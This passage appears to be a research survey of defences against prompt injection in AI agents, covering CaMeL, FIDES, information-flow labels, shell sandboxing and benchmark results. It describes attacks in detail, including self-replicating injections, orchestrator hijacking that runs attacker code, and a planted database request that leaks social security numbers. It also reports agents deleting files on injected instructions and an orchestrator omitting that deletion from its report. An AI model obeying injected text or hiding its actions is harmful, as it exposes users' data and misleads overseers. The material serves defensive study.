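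The instruction enters the system on line 1, when the program loads the notes, but no model has read it yet.

The reader receives the instruction on lines 2 and 3. An instruction to delete files or write to someone else fails because the reader has no tools and the program has no line for either action. The attacker can still make the reader return a false document name or a false address. Both satisfy the schema, because the name is valid text and the address is a valid address.

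If the name is false, line 4 fetches the wrong file, perhaps a list of salaries. This does no harm yet, because the file is only stored in a variable. The file's capabilities can record who may read it.

The policy matters most on line 5, where the attack would do its damage. The interpreter has a record that the recipient's address came from the notes. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, the system requires approval before sending. A second rule could require that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment, which would stop the salary list from going to Bob even though his address is genuine.

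The same check applies when nobody has attacked, because Bob's real address also comes from the notes. If he isn't a known contact, the user has to approve it too. The system tracks where an address came from but can't check whether it is the right one. Some manipulation also gets through, since a false document name can still cause the system to send Bob the wrong file if he is allowed to read both.

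### How well it works

In a passage that Willison quotes, CaMeL's designers wrote that their approach "effectively solves" AgentDojo. This can't mean that the agent completes every task, because Tallam and Miller (2025), who work at the security company SentinelAI, cite a completion rate of 67% in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. *Operationalizing CaMeL* was written within a few months of CaMeL's release, so the figure probably comes from an early version of CaMeL's evaluation.

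*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL with nine other defences on three of AgentDojo's suites (banking, Slack and travel) and five models, using attacks that adapted to each defence. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models. Two filters in the comparison reduced task completion by between a quarter and a half on every model, so CaMeL must have reduced it by at least a quarter on those four.

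Ma and colleagues explain that rewording an injection doesn't help against a system that tracks where values come from, as long as the system's policies are correct. The large loss of utility may partly reflect their use of mostly small, fast models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Writing a correct program for data one hasn't seen is hard, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found in tests with several agents that the strongest models generally lost less utility.

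Girrens and Wang measured the fixed plan and the checks on data separately, though in their own system. SPA also writes a complete plan before any tool runs. Where CaMeL has a policy for each tool, SPA labels every value by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and applies one general rule about which values may go where. It can also hide the descriptions of the installed tools from the planner, in case an attacker wrote one of them. The planner then works with imaginary tools invented from the user's request, and a later step matches these to real ones. With GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, the results on AgentDojo were:

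| Set-up | Utility without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan only | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Fixed plan and data rules | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed plan, tool descriptions hidden | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Fixed plan, data rules, tool descriptions hidden | 6.7% | 0.0% |

The fixed plan alone stopped all but four of 949 attacks. The data rules stopped those four but also cut the number of completed tasks almost in half, because they rejected about 53% of plans before execution. The rejected plans usually passed something from an untrusted source to a tool that required trusted input, as many legitimate tasks must. Hiding the tool descriptions reduced the number of completed tasks by even more, because the matching step failed about three-quarters of the time.

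The benchmark probably understates the benefit of the data rules, which seem not worthwhile on these figures. Most of its attacks try to make the agent do something the user never requested, and a fixed plan already prevents that. But an assistant that pays invoices faces a different kind of attack, in which it makes the payment the user requested but sends it to the wrong account.

CaMeL also takes more computation than a single model. Tallam and Miller estimate that using two models doubles the number of calls, and that reading ten emails one by one could take more than ten seconds at GPT-4's speed. The doubling is only a rough estimate, because an ordinary agent calls its model again after every tool result, whereas CaMeL's planner may need only one call for the whole task. CaMeL's designers add that the reader can be a smaller and cheaper model, since extracting an address is easier than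 writing a program. The reader might also run on the user's own computer, and then the company hosting the planner would never see the user's emails.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Ma and colleagues sort user requests by how much they leave open. "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt" leaves out the amount and the payee, but a planner can still write a program that reads the file and then sends the money. If the request is to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, the planner can't know which tools it will need until it has read the page, so it can't write the program before reading untrusted text.

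According to *AgentDyn*, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan, whereas all 60 of AgentDyn's own tasks do. CaMeL completed none of the 60 with any of the four models in the main comparison. Without a defence, three of those models completed between 52% and 60%. No attack on CaMeL succeeded either, but this is weak evidence of security because it completed no tasks. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with *AgentDyn*, also found that CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks.

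A score of zero is surprising, because in 52 of the 60 requests, by ROPE's classification, the user names the action they want. But the tasks also include steps that the requests don't mention. For example, the agent may have to log in before it can check out, and the login may require a code that has just arrived by email. CaMeL's programs can contain branches, so a planner that predicted the login page could have included a branch for it. But the average AgentDyn task takes about seven steps across three applications, and one unexpected step is enough to make the program fail.

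Letting the planner see the results and revise its plan gives untrusted text a way back in. Girrens and Wang's SPA therefore calls the planner only once per request. If the plan fails a check, the system stops without sending the planner the reason, since repeated attempts could become a channel for an attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues agree that most failed tasks in their tests came from committing to a plan too early, but reply that more capable models cope better. That seems right for steps a good planner could foresee, but even a highly capable model cannot predict the contents of a to-do list it has not read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and prefer agents that give up some tasks in exchange for security. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents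 that operate a screen by having the planner write checks and branches for what might appear there.

### Working with values the planner can't see

Hiding values from the planner can also cause mistakes, even without an attacker. Ma and colleagues describe two in PFI, another system that gives its planner opaque variables. In the first, a user asked the agent to summarize a document and email the summary to Lily, who had sent the link. The planner chose the wrong variable and addressed the email to the user. In the second, a user wanted a set of SSH keys, which control access to servers and code, sent to a colleague whose address was in the inbox. The planner couldn't see the address, so it invented one and sent the keys there.

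This doesn't seem to happen often enough to rule out the approach. Girrens and Wang divided AgentDojo's tasks into series of requests, so that later requests had to use results from earlier ones. When the planner saw only descriptions of the stored results, the agent completed 62.5% of tasks. Showing it the actual values raised task completion to 65.9% and attack success from 0.3% to 0.6%.

The planner also needs the format of each tool's output in advance. An ordinary agent can call a tool and find the date in the result, but CaMeL's planner has to write the extraction code before any tool runs. AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't specify what the tools return, so Peters-Gill and colleagues, like CaMeL's designers before them, added this information to every description. They regard this as a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

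This is a fair answer for a company that controls its own software, but it is less convincing for an agent that connects to other people's services, where the format can change without notice. The program can instead pass the raw output to the reader and ask for the date. This avoids the formatting problem but requires another model call and gives an injection another chance to change the answer.

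### Writing the policies and approving the exceptions

CaMeL's protection against false arguments depends on how good its policies are. Its designers list the work of writing these policies and keeping them up to date as a limitation. Girrens and Wang make the same criticism. A separate policy for each tool can express rules that a general ordering of trust can't, but the guarantee depends on every policy being correct and complete. Their alternative, a single rule for all tools, still needs someone to assign trust levels to each tool, and this rule nearly halved SPA's utility.

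The choice of policies also affects any measurement of CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without policies, partly because any set they picked would have been arbitrary and determined the results. A company whose policies are stricter or looser than those in a test can therefore infer little from the completion rate measured there.

Tallam and Miller expect the problem to grow in large organizations. A firm with hundreds of tools could end up with hundreds of small policy programs that repeat or contradict each other. They suggest a shared library of rules, such as one that allows sharing only within the company. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he struggles with access policies himself. He is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about them, and he hopes for well-chosen defaults.

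When a policy can't approve a call, the system can ask the user, who may not be paying attention. In 2023, Willison predicted that people who have to approve everything would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. CaMeL's designers also acknowledge this danger. Willison illustrates how easily attention lapses with the case of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

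Asking for approval of the whole plan at the start would mean fewer interruptions, but *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) warns that even experts can approve a bad plan if the agent presents it confidently. In CaMeL, approval at the start would also miss the attack on Bob's document, because the plan is sound and the false address appears only once the program is running.

Tallam and Miller would ask the user for approval less often. In their proposal, reading public or openly shared internal data needs only a basic check of where the arguments came from. Moving a user's own files needs a quick confirmation if any argument is untrusted, and sending an email or making a payment needs the full policy check and a stronger form of approval. They give no results from testing this on CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracking the flow of data could make approval requests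 easier to answer. CaMeL already records that the address came from the meeting notes, so it could include this in the request. A user who learns that an outsider can edit those notes has a reason to check the address before approving.

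## Tracking where information came from

CaMeL can show its user that Bob's address came from the meeting notes because its interpreter records which values went into each new one. This is an application of information flow control, a general method that Dorothy Denning set out for ordinary programs in a 1976 paper, *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Every piece of data carries a label, anything a program computes from the data inherits that label, and the system checks the label before taking an action that matters. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists several agent systems that now apply this method to tool calls.

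### Labels and the rule for combining them

An integrity label records whether an attacker could have written the data. In the simplest version it is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label records who may see the data, and its simplest version is either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high).

Denning's model orders labels by how much they restrict. The notation ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that data with label ℓ₁ may flow to a place with label ℓ₂. T ⊑ U holds because treating trusted data as untrusted does no harm, and L ⊑ H holds for a similar reason. Any two labels also have a join, written ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. An ordering with a join for every pair (and a matching lower bound, which agents don't need) is a lattice. If a program computes z from x and y, then

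ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y

A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted (T ⊔ U = U), and secret if any of its inputs is secret (L ⊔ H = H).

A confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers. The join is then the intersection of the lists, because anyone who reads the combination learns about both parts.

Suppose an assistant writes a note from a budget file and a supplier's email:

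| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Budget file | Trusted | User, Alice, Bob |
| Supplier's email | Untrusted | User, Alice, supplier |
| Note based on both | Untrusted | User, Alice |

Before a tool call, the system checks the labels against a policy. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic policies. The integrity policy permits a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and its arguments, depend on trusted data alone. The confidentiality policy permits data to leave only if every recipient is a permitted reader. In the example, the integrity policy stops the assistant from making a payment based on the note, because the supplier may have influenced the note. The confidentiality policy would let the assistant send the note to Alice, but not to Bob or the supplier.

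The confidentiality policy doesn't stop injections by itself. The supplier's email could still cause the assistant to send Alice something the user never asked for, though it couldn't cause a forbidden disclosure. A system can require an action to satisfy both policies or allow it if it satisfies either one. The second option lets a user send a file to someone who isn't on the file's list of readers, provided nothing untrusted influenced the decision.

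### Why the untrusted label spreads

Any word in a language model's context window may affect any word the model writes, and unlike an ordinary program, the model has no code that shows which inputs each result depends on. The safe rule is therefore to label everything the model writes with the join of all the labels in its context window. This includes its tool calls, since untrusted text may have influenced the choice of tool.

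Under this rule, a label can only become more restrictive. Once an agent opens an untrusted email, the agent's context becomes untrusted, and so does every later action it proposes. The results of those actions inherit the label and return to the context. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) calls this "taint explosion".

Costa and colleagues measured how this tracking affects task completion by adding labels and policy checks to an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. The completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on AgentDojo's banking tasks, from 93.3% to 20% on its Slack tasks, and from 75% to 37% on its workspace tasks. It hardly changed on the travel tasks, because many of their tools could run in an untrusted context as long as no data reached an unauthorized reader.

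### Hiding and inspecting values in FIDES

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, slows this spread by keeping untrusted results in opaque variables, as Willison's design does. It hides a result only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. It can also treat each field separately. For example, the decider might see the dates in a list of emails but only variable names for the subjects and bodies.

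CaMeL's planner commits to a program in advance, whereas the decider in FIDES chooses one action at a time and can respond to what it sees. It has two ways to learn what a variable contains:

- It can inspect the variable, which copies the contents into its context window. FIDES allows this at any time, but the context then takes on the variable's label, and the policies may block later actions.
- It can send the variable to a reader with a question and a required output format. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable, whose label is the join of the context's label and the labels of everything in the query.

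When a user asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague, the decider can pass on the reader's summary without reading it. The user has decided to send the summary and chosen the recipient, so an attacker can affect only the summary itself. A stricter policy could also require the message body to be trusted, but it would block every summary of outside email.

Some tasks depend on the contents, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email contains a request for one. For these, FIDES can record the type of an answer in its label. Types form their own lattice, ordered by how much information they can carry. A true/false value is below a choice from a list, which is below free text. The reader first returns a true/false value for whether there is a meeting request, and the decider inspects it. If it is true, the reader extracts the details into a second variable, which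 goes to the calendar tool without the decider seeing it.

The true/false value is still untrusted, so letting it influence an action breaks the strict rule that only trusted data may do so. Costa and colleagues argue that a policy can reasonably accept a single bit, which amounts to a typed handoff with a label attached. They left this feature out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

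### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. The completion rates with GPT-4o, without attacks, were:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
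| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With checks on, FIDES completed an average of about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent across the four suites. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage was 16 points, and FIDES's score on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Much of the loss with GPT-4o seems to have come from mishandling variables.

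The finding that no attacks succeeded depends on two choices by the researchers. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after reading the runs. The kinds of attack they discounted include those that change the text a user sees without triggering a forbidden action, and a user might well care about those. They also labelled a field untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo targeted it, so the labels were certain to cover the test attacks. A company has to guess which fields an attacker can write to, and if it wrongly labels one as trusted, the policies won't catch an attack that arrives there.

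Many failures were by design. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks require the decider to act on what it reads, compared with 5% in the workspace suite. If the user asks the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, FIDES blocks the payment because it can't determine whether the file's real author or an attacker wrote them.

The agent completed one task partly by luck. A user asked it to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The decider could see the transactions' dates and amounts but not their descriptions. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without looking further. The policy allowed the change because no untrusted data had reached the decider, but the labels couldn't show whether its reasoning was sound.

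### Flows that copy nothing

An explicit flow copies data into a result, as when an agent pastes an account balance into an email. In an implicit flow, data affects a result without being copied into it. If an agent sends a greeting only when the balance is above some threshold, the greeting doesn't contain the balance, but anyone who receives it learns something about the balance. Implicit flows can also affect integrity, as when an untrusted answer determines whether the agent cancels an order.

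FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy. If a run's secret data were replaced with different secrets while its sequence of actions stayed fixed, the publicly visible effects would not change. This allows implicit flows, because different secrets might have led the agent to choose different actions.

Noninterference rules them out as well. It requires that a change to the secret inputs change nothing an outsider can observe, including which actions take place. For integrity, it requires that a change to the untrusted inputs change nothing labelled trusted. If x ~ₙ y means that x and y look identical to an observer who can see only data up to label n, a program f satisfies noninterference when

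x ~ₙ y implies f(x) ~ₙ f(y)

Costa and colleagues argue that this is too strict for agents because it would essentially forbid any tool that writes public data once a tool that reads secrets has run.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that a form of this tracking is workable. It presents LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. A program in LLMbda can prompt a model, run code that the model writes, and branch off a separate conversation to keep untrusted text out of the main one. LLMbda labels values, conversations and the program's current position. If a secret determines which branch of the code runs, everything computed inside that branch is treated as secret too.

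Their theorem covers every program in the language, including code a model generates during the run. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem and the correctness of the interpreter that calls the model. Because models choose words at random, the theorem compares probabilities of outcomes rather than single outcomes. It allows hidden data to leak only through whether a run finishes. If two runs differ only in hidden data and fail to finish with probabilities d₁ and d₂, the statistical distance between their observable results (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is at most (d₁ + d₂)/2. If both runs always finish, their observable results have the same probabilities.

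### Two leaks in CaMeL

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking misses some implicit flows. CaMeL blocks an email sent from inside a branch that depends on a secret balance. But when a branch changes a variable instead, CaMeL updates the variable's label only if that branch runs. Suppose a public variable starts as "high" and the program changes it to "low" when the balance is small. If the balance is large, the program skips the change, so the variable stays "high" and is still labelled public, although its value now reveals that the balance is large.

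Computer scientists described this problem in the 1970s. LLMbda deals with it by stopping the run when code in a secret branch tries to change a public conversation.

The second leak comes from the loop that restarts CaMeL after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt may depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Many systems tolerate one bit per run, and LLMbda's theorem permits it. But CaMeL's retry loop is ordinary Python outside the interpreter that tracks labels, so repeated attempts could reveal a whole secret bit by bit. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes back to the planner, though without a formal guarantee.

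These are gaps in the guarantee more than ready-made attacks, since the planner would have to write a program with the vulnerable structure, and the planner reads no untrusted text. Garby and colleagues found another gap that may matter more in everyday use. When a CaMeL program inserts an untrusted value into a longer text, the result counts as trusted, and programs that compose messages do this constantly.

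### Relaxing a label on purpose

A user who says "pay the bill in this file" wants untrusted data to influence a payment. Practical systems therefore need exceptions such as endorsement, which marks untrusted data as trusted, and declassification, which lets more readers see secret data.

A FIDES policy that accepts true/false values endorses all such values in advance. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer looking at a particular run can't tell whether such a value was a harmless exception or a real leak. In LLMbda, each endorsement is an explicit command in the program. A second theorem shows that endorsing data can't expose secrets, whatever the attacker puts in the untrusted inputs.

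Garby and colleagues built an agent in LLMbda called Randori, which practises on artificial data until its program works and only then runs it on the real account. This avoids CaMeL's retry leak, because the error messages from practice contain no real secrets. On AgentDojo's banking suite without attacks, they obtained these results with GPT-5.2:

| System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Randori, labels enforced | 36 of 48 (75.0%) |
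| CaMeL, no policies | 32 of 48 (66.7%) |
| CaMeL, with policies | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |

The sample is small, with margins of error of about 19 to 27 percentage points, so Randori's lead over CaMeL without policies may be due to chance. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. That rate makes Randori look more secure than it is, because about two-thirds of the attacks needed an action that no reasonable plan for the user's task would contain. Two successes among the remaining 423 attacks is still a very low rate, about 0.5%.

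In both successful attacks, the task was to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The decider had endorsed those contents, as the task seemed to require. Removing the ability to endorse blocked this attack, but with the model Qwen3.7-plus it also lowered task completion from 75% to 62.5%. Randori's decider writes its endorsements before it sees any untrusted data, so an injection can't add one, but the decider can still endorse more than it should.

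*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes the exceptions narrower by having trusted code release a value for only one field of one action. For example, a file path from an error log may fill the path field of an editing tool, but the same log can't be used to choose the tool or mark the edit as approved. In 400 test runs with a coding agent, the system let no unauthorized field, effect or call through and completed 231 tasks (58%) safely. The restrictions or the quality of the agent's work may explain why it didn't complete more.

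*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) proposes FlowSeal, a system for protecting confidentiality. Software labels private records by owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. When necessary, a separate model that can't see the conversation compares the proposed output with the protected records. FlowSeal limited leaks to between 0% and 3.3% of protected items, and completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. Its guarantee is weaker than a purely mechanical one because comparing outputs with protected records depends on a model's judgment. Shim and colleagues also exclude prompt injection from the attacks FlowSeal is meant to stop.

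### Finding out what the model used

Exceptions remove a label that belongs there. A different approach is to avoid adding labels for inputs that had no effect. GIF does this by measuring how much each part of the prompt influenced the output. It makes small changes to the numbers that represent a passage and estimates how far the model's next-word probabilities move. Near the original prompt, it treats the model as a noisy linear channel, for which the information transmitted is

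I = ½ log det(I + τAAᵀ)

On the right, I is the identity matrix, A describes how strongly the changes affect the output, and τ sets the size of the changes. In Štorek and colleagues' example, a job applicant's CV contains a planted instruction. GIF attributed 82 bits of influence on the hiring recommendation to that instruction and 27 to the employer's criteria. Across three benchmarks, it found nearly all the harmful flows. Small models could also replace models up to 200 times their size in the analysis, which matters because commercial providers rarely expose a model's internals.

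The proof behind GIF covers only small changes near the original prompt. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sightline* that the signal fades when the model is confident. For a choice between two words with probabilities p and 1 − p, the sensitivity is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Untrusted text that completely determines a confident "yes" can therefore appear to have almost no influence.

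Sightline instead uses attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the usual design of a language model) moves information from one word to another. Xu and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, an input that gets no attention can't affect the output. But models attend at least slightly to everything, and an input that gets little attention can still determine the output. Sightline is therefore trained on labelled examples to detect which inputs a model used, with its threshold set to miss about 1% of real information flows.

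On code from 2,103 groups of software projects, it removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the unnecessary labels. Only 12% to 14% of inputs had no effect on the output, so this amounts to roughly 5% to 9% of all labels. An agent with a long history probably has more irrelevant material in its context and could benefit more. The 1% figure is an average that assumes new cases resemble the examples used to set the threshold, and an attacker has an incentive to look for cases that don't.

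*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, a tool that tracks influence after a run has finished. It looks for reworded content and tests whether an action would still have happened without a suspect source. It also follows data that an agent stores in one session and retrieves in another. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 on a measure that combines missed flows and false alarms, against 0.522 for FIDES. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because its creators built the benchmark around the flows they designed the tool to find. NeuroTaint can help explain an incident, but it runs too late to block the action.

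### Planning around the policies

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests were unfair to labelled systems. Those tests counted a task as failed when a policy blocked an action, but let the unprotected agent act without asking anyone, even though many commercial agents ask for approval before consequential actions. A fairer test would compare how often each agent has to interrupt its user.

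The agent Prudentia adds planning to FIDES. FIDES doesn't give its decider the policies, so the decider may inspect a variable needlessly and have its next action blocked. Prudentia gives its decider the current labels and each tool's policy, and requires it to explain why it needs to inspect a variable before doing so. The decider can also ask the user to endorse the variable's contents. If an email lists ten errands, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. If no consequential action will follow, the decider can read the email without asking.

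On AgentDojo with o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks with an average of 19.2 approval requests across the whole benchmark, compared with 75.7% and 36.8 requests for FIDES. Only completed tasks count towards the requests, but the small difference in completion can't explain a reduction of almost half. With no approvals allowed, the results for o3-mini were:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
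|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.3% |
| Ordinary with labels | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

On WASP's web tasks, Prudentia stopped every attack and never needed approval. These tasks were easy because posting a comment or voting for a post doesn't require reading anything hidden.

The tests assume that the user answers every request correctly. This assumption matters more for an endorsement than for the approval of a single action. A user who endorses the errand email without noticing a planted instruction has approved every action that follows from that instruction. Ten separate requests would have given the user ten chances to notice it, though the user might have started clicking automatically, as Willison predicted.

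### Labels in a command shell

Prudentia can check an action in advance because the tools in these tests have predictable effects. But a coding agent often works through a shell, where one command may start several programs, read hundreds of files and contact outside servers. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks what a command does as it runs.

Flowsh isolates each command and records the files it opens and the servers it contacts. The command's label is the join of the agent's context label and the labels of those inputs. Flowsh checks a network request before sending it, because a sent request can't be undone. It holds file changes in a temporary layer and applies them only if the policy or the user allows them. Labels stay attached to files, so an untrusted download is still untrusted when the agent opens it in a later session.

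Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office-style tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They compared it with a lax sandbox that permits every operation but asks for approval when it can't guarantee safety:

| Tasks | System | Completed | Requests per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 |
| Office | Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 |
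| Terminal-Bench | Lax sandbox | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | Flowsh | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Flowsh reduced requests by factors of 5.8 and 22.5, but completion rates fell by 8 to 10 percentage points. Some of that drop has nothing to do with labels. In 21 of the 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs, the task needed a program to keep running in the background, and Flowsh closes everything when a command ends. Completed tasks also took 17% to 34% longer with Flowsh.

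In their attack tests, Kim and colleagues assumed that once the attacker's text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. When no approvals were available, all 51 attacks succeeded under the lax sandbox and none of 40 succeeded under Flowsh. When the user could approve requests, Flowsh's first request concerned the attack itself in 39 of 45 runs. The simulated user always refused such requests, but real users may not. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that people approve about 93% of the requests its coding agent makes.

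The office tasks also show that labels still block many tasks that combine untrusted and private data. Without approvals, Flowsh completed all 24 runs whose data was entirely trusted or entirely public, but only 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted data with private data, such as comparing papers from the web with a confidential design. With approvals, it completed 21 of them, with about 2.5 approval requests each.

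## How injected text travels between agents

CaMeL, FIDES and Flowsh all track where text came from, but many multi-agent systems don't. In a common arrangement, an orchestrator splits the user's task into parts and sends each part to a sub-agent as an ordinary message. The sub-agent does its part, for example by searching a database or opening a web page, and replies in ordinary text. The orchestrator reads the reply and decides which agent to call next.

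This arrangement does not separate reading text from deciding what to do. Even an orchestrator whose only tool is calling other agents can make one of them send an email or run a program. Injected text can reach the orchestrator in one sub-agent's reply and then reach other sub-agents in the orchestrator's next message. It can also spread through memory, which agents may share or a new sub-agent may copy from its parent.

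Attack success rates vary widely. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to teams of agents and measured an average success rate of 12.9% against unprotected teams across five models. Studies that used older models, or attacks tailored to one system, report much higher rates.

### Text that copies itself

An injection that works on one agent may not reach the next, because the first agent's reply may not include the injected text. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied self-replicating injections, which also make each agent repeat them to the next, in chains of agents built from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, ordinary injections often failed to get past the second agent, while self-replicating ones could travel further. The self-replicating injections' success rate was still about 20% lower than when all the agents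 shared the complete conversation, since a single agent that failed to repeat the text would stop it from spreading.

Attacks succeeded more often overall against GPT-4o than against GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o was better at ignoring the planted text. GPT-3.5 tended to garble the text or fail at the attacker's task, much as weak models do on AgentDojo.

Lee and Tiwari also tried a simple defence that puts the sending agent's name at the start of each message. By itself, it lowered attack success by only 5%. Combined with marking agents' text with a special symbol, it stopped every attack they tried. The combination may be weaker than this suggests, because marking alone had also stopped every attack until they adapted the attack to it, after which 76% of attempts succeeded.

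Two years later, *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested self-replicating text on unmodified copies of OpenClaw in a private network. OpenClaw agents load their configuration files at the start of every session and can also edit them, so text planted in one survives a restart. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attacks succeeded. The text spread through up to five agents in a row, and when it died out, it was mainly because models had reworded it. OpenClaw already had a sandbox that stopped the attack completely, but none of the deployments the researchers observed had switched on the controls that would have stopped the text from replicating.

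Injected text can spread between agents without looking like an attack. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes agents that spread a goal by openly persuading other agents to adopt it, both in ordinary messages and in files that remain after a conversation ends. It also reports that these goals failed to spread to agents that had received an explicit warning about self-propagating ideas. Such a warning is easy to add, but it relies on the model to heed it.

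### Misleading the orchestrator

Injected text doesn't need to copy itself from agent to agent if it can get the orchestrator to direct the other agents. Orchestrators choose the next step based on sub-agents' reports of what worked and what went wrong. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that a web page or file could contain text that looked like part of such a report. The sub-agent that opened the page or file relayed the text, and the orchestrator responded by calling an agent that could run code.

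Unlike in a single-agent hijack, the agent that does the damage never sees the page containing the injected text. It is following its own orchestrator, and the sub-agent that reads the page can stay on its task and do nothing harmful. Security researchers call the agent that does the damage a confused deputy, because someone without authority has tricked it into using authority it legitimately holds.

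Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks. One of them, AutoGen, offers several ways of choosing the next agent, and they tried three. In the main test, the user asked the system to look at a malicious web page, and the attack succeeded if the system ran the attacker's program:

| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a task ledger | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
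| AutoGen, orchestrator without a ledger | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The reported average success rates for the five set-ups range from 45% to 64%, although the rates for individual models imply higher averages for four of them. Three older kinds of indirect injection succeeded at most 1% of the time.

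Putting the agents in a fixed order didn't help. Each agent still read part of the other agents' history, and the order fixed only whose turn it was, whereas CaMeL's program fixes the actions. Refusals by individual agents didn't reliably help either. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program, another agent wrote one with a warning not to run it, and a third agent ran it.

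These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better, but orchestrators still sometimes accept what sub-agents tell them. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which the orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, had one sub-agent summarize a web page and another verify the summary. The page contained an instruction to delete a file, and both sub-agents followed it. The orchestrator accepted both results and gave the user the summary without mentioning the deletion. The verifying sub-agent was a poor check because it had read the same page. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

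### Getting around access control

A company can limit what its agents read based on who is using them. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protects private data. Their orchestrator had two sub-agents, one that turned questions into database queries and one that sent emails. The database had a public table of employee information and a private table that included social security numbers. The database agent could see the private table only when the current user had permission.

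An attacker without that permission can't get the numbers by asking for them, however the request is worded. But the attacker can write a request in a field of the public table and wait for a user with permission to ask a harmless question that involves that field. The database agent then reads the attacker's text while it has access to both tables. It fetches the numbers and returns them to the orchestrator along with the attacker's request, and the orchestrator has the email agent send them out. The access rules work as designed, because they check the user's permission and the user has it.

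Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials per model. The ranges below cover three sizes of database:

| Model | Questions per successful attack, attacker knows the database's layout | Questions per successful attack, attacker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no success | no success |
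| Claude Sonnet 4 | no success | no success |

An injection that succeeds only once in 500 tries could still matter. Naik and colleagues estimate that at that rate, a company of 100 people would leak data within five days. Their estimate works out to one question per person per day and assumes that each question touches the planted text.

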